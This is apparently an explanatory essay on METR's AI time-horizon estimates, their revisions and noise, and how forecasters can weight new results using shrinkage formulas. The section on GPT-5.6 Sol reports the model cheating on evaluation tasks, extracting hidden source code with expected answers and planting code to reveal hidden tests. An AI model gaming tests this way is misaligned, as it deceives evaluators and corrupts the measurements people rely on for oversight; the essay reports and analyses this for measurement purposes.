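Horizons run from minutes to hours, so it makes sense to calculate the revision slope on logarithms, where going from 5 minutes to 10 counts as much as going from 100 to 200. For these seven pairs, the slope is about 1.26. If one model's first horizon was double another's, its revised horizon on the fitted line is about 2.4 times as long. The geometric mean of the seven horizons fell by only 4%, but their spread grew. On this evidence, METR's first values were too close together, and a forecaster who had pulled the highest ones down towards the average would have made them less accurate.

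That conclusion rests on the two versions of GPT-4. Without them the slope is about 1.03, and the other five horizons rose by 23% on average. The fits with and without them give similar predictions for a model near the middle of the table, but not for one beyond its end. For a model first estimated at ten hours on the old tasks, the line through all seven pairs predicts a revised estimate of about 18 hours, and the line through the five recent models predicts about 13.

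The usual formula gives the slope of 1.26 a margin of error from about 1.1 to 1.4, but it assumes that the seven revisions are independent, and two of them are for versions of the same model. The evidence that the slope exceeds 1 is therefore weaker than that range suggests. For the five recent models alone, the margin runs from 0.6 to 1.5, so their revisions don't establish whether METR's high values needed raising or lowering relative to the others.

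The change in tasks is a bigger difficulty. METR ran three models on both sets of tasks with the old software, which isolates the effect. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's stayed at 56, and o3's rose from 94 to 116, so o3's horizon went from 10 times GPT-4o's to 19 times. Much of the extra spread may therefore come from the change METR acknowledged in what the horizon measures, and another mix of tasks could reverse the increase.

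Changing the software mattered less, but it showed how much a horizon can move in what was close to a simple re-test. On the old tasks, switching from Vivaria to Inspect lowered GPT-4o's horizon from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 and o3's from 94 to 78, and raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 to 164. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5 moved by less than 10%. The typical change was a little over a quarter, up or down. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with Vivaria, perhaps because its prompts suited them, but random variation between runs probably explains a good part of the other changes. On the new suite, the two programs gave nearly identical horizons for the three models METR tested.

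METR also kept 155 of its 170 original tasks, altering some of them, and these make up about two-thirds of the new suite. A task that made a model look too good the first time probably did so again. The revised values are therefore closer to the first ones than values from a fresh set of tasks would be, which pulls the slope towards 1. It also isn't very reassuring that most revised values fell inside the old intervals, because METR calculated those intervals to cover the results that an entirely new set of tasks might give.

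METR also did not choose at random which models to measure again. It left out models that companies had withdrawn, some that needed major changes to their scaffold, and those that had been far behind the leaders at release. As with benchmark scores, there is little evidence on how well the first estimates for weaker models hold up.

### What the revision did to the trend

Forecasters usually care more about the *doubling time* than about one model's horizon. The doubling time is how long the horizon of the best available models takes to double. METR estimates it by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the models' horizons against their release dates.

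| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The new tasks left the long-run doubling time unchanged, partly because METR reused its old values for the three earliest models, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. For models since 2023, the new tasks shortened the doubling time by a fifth. A slope of 1.26 between old and new horizons would have about this effect, because it would steepen the trend by the same factor, and 165 days divided by 1.26 is 131 days. The closeness of the match is partly a coincidence, since METR fitted the two trends to slightly different sets of models.

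The estimated doubling time depends more on the trend line's starting date than on the choice of tasks. On the new suite, it is 196 days if the line begins in 2019 and 89 days if it begins in 2024, so a doubling time is hard to interpret without the period it covers. Re-measuring old models can't settle whether, or when, progress has sped up.

### Claude Opus 4.6

The January suite increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which narrowed the interval for Opus 4.5. But on 20 February, METR added Anthropic's next model, Claude Opus 4.6, with a time horizon of about 14.5 hours, already near the top of what the suite could measure. On 3 March, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting program, and the estimate fell to 11 hours 59 minutes.

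The program had been subtracting a penalty that grew with *β*, which biased its fits toward shallow curves. For a strong model, most tasks are shorter than the horizon, and results on those tasks fix the upper part of the curve, so a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. If a model passes 80% of one-hour tasks, for example, the curve crosses 50% at four hours when *β* is 1 and at about ten hours when *β* is 0.6. For a weak model, most tasks are longer than the horizon, and a shallower curve crosses 50% at a shorter task length. If the model passes 20% of one-hour tasks, the crossing is at 15 minutes when *β* is 1 and at 6 minutes when *β* is 0.6. The mistake had therefore made the gap between strong and weak models' estimated horizons too wide. Correcting it narrowed the spread that January's new tasks had widened.

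In an analysis published later in March, METR recalculated the horizon under other assumptions. Every row below uses the same Anthropic model and the same runs.

| Calculation for Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| First reported value, February | about 14.5 hours |
| After the correction in March | 12.0 hours |
| Every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes counted as a pass | about 9 hours |
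| One value of *β* for all models | about 8.3 hours |
| Adjusted for noise in task times | 7.6 hours |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 hours |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5.3 hours |

The 9-hour figure is the oddest, because better performance produced a lower horizon. Opus 4.6 had failed a few very easy tasks that take only minutes. A steep curve would make such failures almost impossible, so the fitted curve was shallower and crossed 50% at a longer task length. When METR replaced the failures with passes, the curve steepened and the horizon dropped by a quarter, or about three hours.

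Using one *β* for every model avoids some of this trouble. METR tested its alternatives by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and predicting each model's results on that family. The version with a shared *β* predicted best. That is a good reason to prefer 8.3 hours to 12, though the advantage was measured across all the models and may not hold for the top one.

For the private-task figure, METR excluded 34 tasks whose text is publicly available, in case models had seen them in training. This changed the horizon by 5% to 10% in either direction for most models, but cut it by 40% for Opus 4.6. Nearly all of that cut came from five machine-learning research problems from a test called RE-Bench. On four of them, Opus 4.5's success rates had ranged from 0% to 50%, while Opus 4.6's ranged from 86% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple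 checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 was also good at other problems that involve optimising a program, so the scores were probably genuine. If so, the 12-hour figure is no less legitimate than the 7-hour one, and the gap between them shows how much a horizon can depend on a few tasks.

All of these recalculations lowered the estimate, roughly as one would expect for a record-holder. METR concentrated on Opus 4.6 because it was near the limit of what the task suite could measure, which made its estimate the most sensitive. The published interval of 5.3 to 66 hours included all the recalculated values. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, warned against taking the 12-hour estimate literally. Someone who had relied on that estimate alone would still have had reason to halve it within a month.

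### Noise in the longest task times

The adjustment for noisy task times concerns how long tasks take humans. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and researchers had estimated the rest. METR compared repeated timings of the same tasks and found that about 80% of individual human times fall within a factor of three of the true length. About 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four.

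Errors this large are tolerable in the middle of the range because they tend to cancel. For example, a three-hour task labeled as one hour offsets a one-hour task labeled as three. They don't cancel at the top, because the tasks with the longest labels are disproportionately ones whose labels are too long. This is the winner's curse again, among tasks instead of models. Suppose ten tasks all truly take eight hours, and a researcher estimates each one separately with the error METR found. As with the highest of ten equal scores, the longest estimate will be 1.54 standard errors too high on average, which typically makes it about 40 hours. A model that can do eight-hour tasks will then pass a task labeled as 40 hours. The actual exaggeration is smaller, because real tasks differ in length and METR's suite has none above 30 hours.

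METR measured the effect in two ways. In the simpler one, it treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, which cut recent models' horizons by 10% to 15%. Some fall was inevitable, because shortening the labels shortens the horizons. Some models still had horizons above eight hours, which suggests that a few implausibly long labels were not responsible for their results.

In the other method, METR added random errors to the task times, refitted the curve 200 times at each level of added error, and recorded how much the horizon rose on average as the errors grew. Extending that trend back to zero error reduced Opus 4.6's estimated horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. METR puts little weight on the exact figure because adding as much error as the data already contain sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes raised it by 150%. It couldn't rule out a true exaggeration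 of anywhere from zero to 60%.

For models before Opus 4.5, the same adjustment barely changed the 50% horizon. Forecasters correcting for noisy task times should therefore discount only the horizons near the top of the suite's range. Discounting all horizons equally would lower every estimate but leave the newest model's lead exaggerated.

### Why the intervals widen

As a model nears the maximum score on a set of tasks, the margin of error on its score shrinks because the score can't exceed 100%, but its time horizon becomes less certain. The horizon is the task length at which the model's fitted success rate falls to 50%, and it has no upper limit. When a model passes most of the longest tasks, its fitted success rate is still above 50% at the longest task length, so estimating the horizon requires extending the curve beyond the data.

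In resampling, some random draws contain several of the long tasks the model failed, and the curve crosses 50% within the range of the data. Others contain almost none, and the curve crosses 50% far beyond the longest task, at a point that depends mostly on its assumed shape. The upper limit of the interval therefore moves away from the estimate much faster than the lower limit. On the old tasks, the upper limit was 1.8 times the estimate for o3 and 4.4 times for Opus 4.5. METR's additional long tasks reduced the Opus 4.5 figure to 2.3. For Opus 4.6, the upper limit was 5.5 times the estimate, while the lower limit was still a little under half the estimate.

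In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its dashboard and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The dashboard also listed GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 as recent models without a published horizon. METR says it publishes an estimate once the model is public and METR is confident in the number, and that it lacks the capacity to test every model. The dashboard's estimates are therefore an incomplete record of the most capable models. Anyone who treated the newest point on the chart as the frontier could have underestimated the frontier even if that point was accurate.

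### GPT-5.6 Sol and the treatment of cheating

In June 2026, METR's time horizon estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol varied by a factor of more than 20 depending only on the scoring rules. METR (2026) tested the model before its release and detected cheating more often than in any public model it had run on its standard scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it put code into its intermediate submissions that would reveal the hidden tests.

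METR's usual rule is to count such attempts as failures. It also calculated the horizon in two other ways from the same runs:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three results a robust measurement.

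None of the rules measures how often Sol could have finished the tasks honestly, which is what a forecaster wants to know. Counting a cheat as a failure probably understates that rate, since Sol might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting it as a success credits Sol with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts would be fair if Sol cheated at random, but it left METR with no data on several long tasks, the ones that matter most for a horizon in this range.

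To judge Sol, METR fell back on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, which suggested that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones on software and research tasks. That makes 11 hours a more sensible starting point than 270, though the true value is quite possibly somewhat higher. The stated interval of 5 to 40 hours is of limited help because it takes the scoring rule as given and so, as with the early estimates of R0, leaves out the choice that mattered most. Even the amount of cheating may depend on the test, since METR believes that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can change how often a model cheats.

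### Longer tasks and outside reanalyses

By the autumn, METR was judging the strongest models mainly by means other than time horizons. For its evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) relied primarily on information from Anthropic and on one task, a contest to speed up the training of a small language model on a limited budget. It concluded that Mythos 5.2 was substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. That may well be right, but one task and the developer's account can't provide an interval like those on the time horizon chart.

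METR updated its time horizon chart on 20 November. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models on abilities that matter for AI research. The update added tasks that take people far longer than those in the original suite, and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The exponential growth therefore continued when the tasks changed again, at least for work with checkable answers.

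Newsroom America also gives four months as the doubling time on the original plot. The original figure was about seven months, and four is closer to what METR later found for recent models. Readers who relied on the article would not learn that the recent pace is faster than the long-run one.

For the update, METR also tested AI models on tasks that call for judgement. Its staff scored evaluations that the models had designed and found none useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Even a more precise time horizon for well-specified software tasks would therefore be little guide to how models perform on this kind of work.

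People outside METR's team have also questioned the scale itself. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed results for 26 AI models on the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. He found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and tasks that take them about 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though each is a tenfold increase. Fithian's method also predicted held-out results better than the standard one.

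In the January revision, the estimates for the two versions of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 and 8.5 minutes to about 3.5. All of these values are in the flat region, where a small change in how many tasks a model passes can change its horizon a lot. The falls of 35% and 57% may therefore reflect only slight changes in measured performance, and these two models are the reason the revision slope was 1.26 instead of about 1. The flat region may also have made progress look unusually fast while the leading models were passing through it, which would affect any trend that starts in 2023.

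On 29 November, a writer who posts as ErnestScribbler published *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), which carried the uncertainty in human task times through to the final results. This widened the intervals around the horizons by 14%. Counting failed human attempts as evidence that a task takes longer raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, so not every reasonable change to the method lowers them. METR had left failures out because people often gave up for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

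The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of this analysis. If all the human times are wrong by the same factor, all the horizons are too, which moves the whole line on a logarithmic chart up or down without changing its slope. The doubling time would be wrong if the error grew with the length of the task. That could happen if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, but ErnestScribbler could not test this without further data. The reanalysis also kept METR's tasks, so it did not test the effect of changing them. January's change of tasks had moved the doubling time by a fifth.

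Errors in the level of the time horizon estimates still matter less for long-range forecasts than errors in the doubling time. If every horizon were 2.3 times too high and the true doubling time were 131 days, AI models would reach any given horizon about five months later than the chart implies. Going from a 12-hour horizon to a 167-hour one, about a month of full-time work, would take about 11 months if the doubling time were 89 days, but about two years if it were 196 days.

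These calculations assume that growth continues at a constant rate, which the data can't establish. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four growth curves to the results from the January suite. All four matched the existing horizons about equally well, but their predictions of future horizons differed widely.

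## How to calculate the weight of a new result

Before METR measured Claude Opus 4.6, forecasters could already guess its time horizon from the trend in earlier models. Their guess was uncertain, and so was the measurement. The best estimate lies between the two, closer to the more reliable one. Statisticians call this *shrinkage*, because it moves a noisy result part of the way towards what people expected beforehand:

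updated estimate = *w* × new result + (1 − *w*) × prior expectation

The weight *w* runs from 0, which ignores the new result, to 1, which takes it at face value.

### Where the formula comes from

Let *t* be the typical distance between the expectation and the true value, and *s* the typical distance between the measurement and the true value. Assume for now that neither is too high or too low on average, and that their errors are unrelated. The error in the updated estimate is then *w* times the measurement's error plus (1 − *w*) times the expectation's error. Unrelated errors add in squares, so the average squared error is

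*w*²*s*² + (1 − *w*)²*t*²

This is smallest where its derivative with respect to *w*, which is 2*ws*² − 2(1 − *w*)*t*², equals zero. Solving for *w* gives

*w* = *t*² / (*t*² + *s*²)

If the measurement and the expectation are equally uncertain, *w* is 0.5. If the measurement is twice as uncertain as the expectation, *w* is 0.2, and if it is half as uncertain, *w* is 0.8. The updated estimate has a typical error of *s* × √*w*, which is smaller than both *s* and *t*, so even a poor measurement improves a little on the expectation alone.

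Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities when evidence arrives, gives the same formula if both uncertainties follow bell curves. The formula also explains the revision slope. If first values differ from expectations partly because models really differ (by *t*) and partly because of noise (*s*), a line fitted to accurate revised values against the first values has a slope of *t*²/(*t*² + *s*²). Forecasters can therefore use the slope from past revisions as a weight for the next result.

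Publishers often state something close to *s*, but they don't publish *t*. *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations* (Efron and Morris, 1975) explains how to estimate *t* from a group of similar results. If the true values were all equal, the variance of the results would be about *s*². Any variance beyond that comes from real differences and is an estimate of *t*². Charles Stein had shown that, with three or more results, this kind of shrinkage gives a lower total squared error, on average, than leaving the results alone, whatever the true values are. Scientific American's *Stein's Paradox in Statistics* calls this a paradox because the average of past events is usually the best guess about the future.

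Efron and Morris tried the method on 18 baseball players. They used each player's batting average (the share of attempts that produce a hit) after 45 attempts in the 1970 season to predict his average for the rest of the season. The early averages were only slightly more spread out than luck alone would have made them, so *w* was just 0.21. Using this weight to shrink each player's average towards the group average cut the total squared error by a factor of 3.5 and improved the prediction for 15 of the 18 players.

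The method did worse for Roberto Clemente, who began with an average of .400. Shrinkage lowered the prediction for him to .290, but he hit .346 for the rest of the season. A group average is a poor expectation for someone with a better record than the group's, and Clemente's earlier seasons had shown that he was exceptionally good. Efron and Morris had included him as a test for that reason. When they limited how far the method could move any one player's estimate, the prediction for Clemente rose to .334 and the total error fell further.

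### Discounts estimated from clinical trials

Medicine has enough past results to estimate the discount closely. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (van Zwet, Schwab and Senn, 2020) uses 23,747 trials from the Cochrane database of medical reviews. It expresses each result as a number of standard errors from zero. On that scale measurement noise has a variance of 1, so subtracting 1 from the variance of the results gives the variance of the true effects. The median true effect was 0.84 standard errors. A trial that just reached statistical significance typically overstated the true effect by a factor of 1.7.

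The simple formula shrinks every result by the same proportion. The clinical data call for a proportion that depends on the size of the result, because most treatments have small effects and a few have very large ones. Van Zwet's team described this population with a mixture of four bell curves, which implies the following:

| Result, in standard errors from zero | Share of the result to keep |
|---|---|
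| 1 | 56% |
| 2 | 63% |
| 4 | 80% |
| 8 | 95% |

A result eight standard errors from zero almost certainly comes from one of the few treatments with a large effect, so it needs little shrinkage. AI progress also includes occasional large jumps, such as GPT-6 Astra's on ARC-AGI-3. A forecaster who shrank such a result as heavily as a routine one would underestimate the improvement, as happened with Clemente.

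The right discount also depends on which past results go into the calculation. *A proposal for informative default priors scaled by the standard error* (2020) used 178 late-stage trials that compared a treatment with a placebo. In that group, a result that just reaches significance should keep about 87% of its size, instead of 63%. Treatments that reach a late-stage trial have usually shown some promise already.

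### Claude Opus 4.6 as an example

The calculation for time horizons works best on logarithms, because being wrong by a factor of two then counts the same in either direction. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes, and Cotra notes that Anthropic released its successor, Opus 4.6, two and a half months later. Those 76 days are 0.58 of METR's 131-day doubling time, so the expected horizon for Opus 4.6 was 1.5 times as long, or about 8 hours.

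METR's estimate after its March correction was 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. A 95% interval is about 3.92 standard errors wide, so *s* is ln(66/5.3)/3.92, or 0.64. The measurement is therefore typically wrong by a factor of 1.9. The table gives the result for two views of how reliable the expectation was.

| Typical error in the expectation | *t* | *w* | Updated estimate | 95% range |
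|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 1.5 | 0.41 | 0.28 | about 9 hours | 4.6–18 hours |
| Factor of 2 | 0.69 | 0.54 | about 10 hours | 3.9–25 hours |

The first estimate, for example, is 8 × (12/8)^0.28. Both ranges are much narrower than METR's interval, mainly because the trend makes a horizon of 40 or 60 hours implausible.

METR's interval is lopsided even on a logarithmic scale, but treating it as symmetrical is only a minor simplification here. Calculating *s* from the lower half alone gives 9.7 and 10.8 hours for the two answers, and calculating it from the upper half alone gives 8.6 and 9.4 hours.

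The formula would also have helped in February, when METR first published the result. The original estimate was 14.5 hours, with an interval that Aigazine, a news site, reported as 6 to nearly 98 hours. The same calculation shrinks that estimate to 9.2 or 10.7 hours. METR's later correction lowered its own estimate by 17%, but would have lowered the shrunken estimates by only 3% and 7%.

A result and its expectation need to use the same tasks, scoring and fitting method. The expectation of 8 hours starts from an uncorrected figure for Opus 4.5, but the correction in METR (2026), the analysis of the fitting mistake, also lowers other recent models' horizons by up to 20%. If the Opus 4.5 figure should have been 10% lower, the expectation would be 7.2 hours and the answers would be 8.3 and 9.5 hours.

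### Why the expectation should follow the trend

The previous record is too low an expectation for a quantity that keeps growing. If a forecaster had expected Opus 4.6 to match Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, the updated estimate would have been 6.7 or 8.2 hours, depending on *t*. The 6.7-hour estimate would have been below the trend, even though the measurement was well above it.

The lag builds up over successive releases if a forecaster always shrinks the new result towards their own last estimate. Suppose horizons grow by half between releases and every measurement is exactly right. With a weight of 0.28 on each new result, the forecaster's estimates would settle at a little over a third of the true horizon. With a weight of 0.54, they would settle at about 70%. Shrinking towards the trend avoids this lag if the trend is right.

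METR's fitting mistake shows how much the choice of expectation matters. Its program pulled each model's *β*, the steepness of the model's success curve, towards zero, which nobody had reason to expect. When METR instead pulled each *β* towards the average for all models, predictions for unseen tasks kept improving as the pull became stronger, until every model had the same *β*. Fithian repeated the comparison with a wider set of measures, and the shared *β* did better than separate ones on 11 of 12. In effect, the best weight for a *β* estimated from one model's data was zero, because those data were too noisy to improve on the average.

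Several uncertainties contribute to *t*. Opus 4.5's horizon had an interval of 170 to 729 minutes, which implies a typical error of a factor of 1.45. The doubling time was also uncertain. The expectation for Opus 4.6 would have been 7.0 hours with METR's 196 days and 9.6 hours with 89 days. Together these uncertainties give a factor of about 1.5, which doesn't yet allow for a model being unusually good or bad for its date. A factor of 2 allows for models that differ from the trend by a typical factor of about 1.8.

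Forecasters' own ranges can also indicate the typical error of a forecast. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best model at the end of the year would have a horizon of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than 40. This range implies a typical error of a factor of 1.8. By early March she thought the forecast was much too conservative, so even this range may have been too narrow.

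The uncertainty grows with the length of the projection, especially when the pace of progress may be changing. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate does not describe time horizons directly, but if a doubling time of 131 days shortened to the same degree, six months of progress would multiply the horizon by between 3.5 and 18. That range alone would make the expectation uncertain by a typical factor of 1.5. Doubt about the trend raises *t* and so gives more weight to new results, whereas people tend to give less weight to a number that seems too good to be true.

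### What to include in the measurement's error

A published interval usually covers only sampling error. The *s* in the formula should cover everything that could make the result differ from the target quantity, including setup differences, scoring rules and faults in the test.

For Opus 4.6, these additions change the weights only slightly. METR found that when it used reasonable alternatives to its success curve, the highest horizon was about 1.5 times the lowest. With a dozen curves, a range of that size implies a typical error of about 0.13 on the logarithmic scale. METR also could not rule out an exaggeration of up to 60% from noise in the human task times, which adds an error of about 0.23. Because the squares of the errors add, *s* rises only from 0.64 to 0.70. The weights fall from 0.28 to 0.25 and from 0.54 to 0.50.

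Dropping the public tasks had lowered the same model's horizon by 40%. METR's interval already reflects the uncertainty from the choice of tasks, so raising *s* further to account for this drop would count the same uncertainty twice.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, the published interval of 5 to 40 hours left out the largest source of error, which was how METR scored attempts at cheating. That interval gives *s* a value of 0.53, and if the expectation is uncertain by a factor of 2, *w* is 0.63. But depending on the scoring, the estimate could be 11 hours or more than 270. If every value in that range is equally likely on a logarithmic scale, *s* doubles to 1.06 and *w* falls to 0.30. METR informally did something similar when it turned to the long-term trend and other benchmarks to judge the model.

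### When to subtract a correction first

The formula assumes that the measurement is as likely to be too high as too low. If an error has a known direction, a forecaster should correct the result for the error's likely size before weighting it, and *s* should include only the uncertainty that remains.

The noise in METR's task times is an error of this kind, because it tends to inflate the horizons of the strongest models. METR roughly estimated that removing the noise would lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%. Taking 30% off the 12 hours leaves 8.4, almost exactly what the trend predicted, so the updated estimate is about 8 hours whatever weight the result gets. The starting value for Opus 4.5 probably also needs a smaller correction. METR has little confidence in the size of the Opus 4.6 adjustment, so an estimate between 8 and 10 hours seems fair.

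Suppose a developer runs an agent ten times on LiveMCPBench, where single runs had a standard deviation of 5.4 points, and publishes only the best score. That score will be too high by an average of 1.54 standard deviations, or 8.3 points. A forecaster who knows this should subtract 8.3 points to correct for the selection before weighting the result.

If ten different models have one published score each and the forecaster is interested in the leader, the usual shrinkage is enough to correct for having picked the highest score. At the extreme, if the models are known to be equally good, *t* is zero, so *w* is zero and every score, including the one that was highest by luck, shrinks to the common average. Van Zwet and his colleagues found that shrinkage essentially removed the winner's curse from their trials. A separate correction for the leader is only for readers who use the raw score,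 since subtracting it after shrinkage would make the same adjustment twice.

### Benchmark scores

Most benchmark scores have much smaller errors than time horizons do. Suppose a forecaster expects a new model to score 70%, give or take 10 points, and it scores 85% on a test with a standard error of 2 points. The weight is 100/(100 + 4), or 0.96, and the updated estimate is 84.4%, which is so close to the score that the forecaster may as well use the score itself.

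This holds only if the forecast is about the same test and setup. The table keeps the same expectation and announced 85% but uses the errors measured for other kinds of score.

| Score and what it is meant to predict | Subtract first | *s* | *w* | Updated estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any score with a standard error of 2 points; same test and setup | 0 | 2 | 0.96 | 84.4% |
| Developer's score on GPQA Diamond; an outside tester's score | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.99 | 83.8% |
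| One run on LiveMCPBench; the average of many runs | 0 | 5.4 | 0.77 | 81.6% |
| Developer's score on a mixture of benchmarks; an outside tester's score | 5 | 11 | 0.45 | 74.5% |

The weight in the last row is probably too low because it relies on Donahue's comparison, where some of the scatter came from mismatched pairs of scores. Even so, the same announcement deserves quite different weights depending on the test and on what the forecaster wants to predict.

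### The first months

Before a result is announced, a forecaster should write down the value they expect on a particular test and setup, and how uncertain they are, because it is hard to judge afterwards what one would have expected. If the forecast is about models that customers can use, the setup should be one that customers can buy.

On announcement day, the developer's figures are often the only ones available. The forecaster should pick the one whose setup matches the forecast, subtract any known bias, and take *s* from past gaps between developers' and outsiders' scores on similar tests. In the last row of the table, for example, the estimate moves from 70% to 74.5%, with a typical error of 7.4 points. If the result lies far outside the range implied by *t* and *s* together, either the measurement or the expectation has a serious fault, and the forecaster should find out which instead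 of averaging the two.

The first outside test may take a while, since METR says a time horizon evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks. The roughly 1,000 runs could in theory finish in a day, but staff also have to choose a scaffold, repair broken tasks, check whether the model had enough computing budget, and review suspected cheating by hand.

When an outside result arrives, the previous estimate becomes the new expectation and the forecaster applies the formula again. Suppose an independent tester reports 78% with a standard error of 3 points. Its weight is 7.4²/(7.4² + 3²), or 0.86, which gives an updated estimate of 77.5% with a typical error of 2.8 points. The developer's figure now has very little weight. If the outside tester had used a poor connection or cut the model's answers short, *s* should have been larger, and the developer's figure would have kept more of its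 weight.

If reviewers later find that the answer key was wrong for a tenth of the test's questions, and no model received credit for them, the corrected scores will be about 11% higher. The estimate rises from 77.5% to 86%, but the scores of earlier models rise in the same proportion. The forecaster needs to recalculate the trend on the corrected test before using it for the next model. Otherwise, the correction will look like a sudden improvement in AI.

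A result should gain weight when new evidence supports it, not simply because time has passed. For most combinations of model and benchmark, only one party has reported a score, and a score that has gone unchecked for three months is no more reliable than when it was first reported. New evidence can also lower the weight, as the discovery of cheating did for GPT-5.6 Sol. It helps to write down which checks would change *s*, such as a second run, a test with the standard scaffold or a review of the answer key, and to leave the weight alone until one of them happens.

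### Errors that measurements share

The formula treats the errors in the expectation and the new result as unrelated, but METR's trend and its newest measurement are based largely on the same tasks. If those tasks happen to be easy for AI, both will be too high.

Whether to include the shared error in *s* depends on what is being forecast. Someone predicting what METR will publish next should leave it out, because it will affect future horizons too. METR's comparisons between models are more precise than its single estimates because the models share some of the same error. If half the variance in Opus 4.6's horizon were shared with the trend, leaving it out would raise the two weights from 0.28 and 0.54 to 0.44 and 0.70, and the corresponding estimates from about 9 and 10 hours to 9.6 and 10.6.

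Testing more models will not remove the error that METR's estimates share, which matters to anyone who wants to know how long a task the model could really handle. ErnestScribbler calculates that a systematic error in the human task times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3. If errors of that size are typical, the updated estimate of 9 hours is uncertain by a factor of about 2.5, not the 1.4 that the formula alone gives. Only timings from other people or tests built from other tasks could reduce this part of the uncertainty.

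Shared errors also limit how much a second test on the same benchmark adds. An outside tester who uses the developer's 198 questions can reveal a faulty setup or a lucky run, but cannot show whether the questions were unusually easy. Treating the two scores as independent would make the estimate look more certain than it is, as happened with the early R0 estimates that used the same case numbers.

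### When the test changes

A weight based on past revisions is reliable only while new results resemble the old ones. Van Zwet and his colleagues acknowledge that many statisticians would refuse to treat a new trial as just another draw from tens of thousands of old ones, and they offer their discount as an addition to other methods. They suggest that the database gives a lower bound on a treatment's chance of success when there are good reasons for optimism, and an upper bound when there are reasons for pessimism.

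The objection is stronger in AI, where tests change more often than trials do. Kinniment and colleagues write in the title of METR's November update that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". After a test changes, forecasters who rely on past revisions may even adjust a new result in the wrong direction. The formula never gives a weight above 1, but METR's horizons had a revision slope of 1.26 in January, and the corrected scores on the hardest FrontierMath problems should have been about 1.66 times the old ones. Those revisions came from changes to the tasks and the answer key, which no estimate of random noise could have predicted.

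A forecaster can use models that have results on both versions of a test to convert the old trend to the new scale, and then apply the formula to new results on that scale. METR's January update made this possible by re-estimating 14 models. With only two or three such models, the conversion will be rough, so *t* should be larger. If no model has results on both versions, the old trend is little help in predicting new results, and the new result should get most of the weight even if its error is large.

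Measuring revisions in units of time horizon can distort the discount even when the test stays the same. Fithian found that task difficulty is roughly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a small change in performance there can move a horizon a long way. A discount estimated from revisions to such short horizons would therefore be too heavy for today's models, whose horizons lie in a range where longer tasks are harder.

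## Whether discounting has made AI forecasts better or worse

A forecaster who hears that Claude Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of 12 hours can doubt the number itself, because it depends on a small set of long tasks and many guesses about how long tasks take humans. The forecaster can also doubt that horizons will keep growing as fast as the number suggests. Each doubt leads to a separate discount, so a forecaster who is right about the measurement can still be wrong about the trend.

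### Doubting the number and doubting the trend

In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours. Cotra calculated that if horizons kept doubling a little less than twice a year, as they had since 2019, the record would be just under 20 hours by the end of the year. Growth had looked faster recently, but she couldn't tell whether this was a real change, so she raised her median forecast only to 24 hours. Seven weeks later, after METR's estimate for Opus 4.6, she withdrew that forecast.

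She based this on the tasks behind the new estimate, not on trust in the estimate itself. METR's suite had 19 software engineering tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably. With ten months of the year left, she no longer found it plausible that AI agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks in December. Her new guess was over 100 hours, if anyone could build tasks long enough to measure it.

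The table shows the two discounts separately. It projects the longest horizon ten months ahead from early March, using METR's three doubling times and two starting points. The first is the published 12 hours, and the second is 8 hours, for someone who thought the true horizon was a third shorter.

| Doubling time | Starting from 12 hours | Starting from 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days (models since 2019) | 35 hours | 23 hours |
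| 131 days (models since 2023) | 60 hours | 40 hours |
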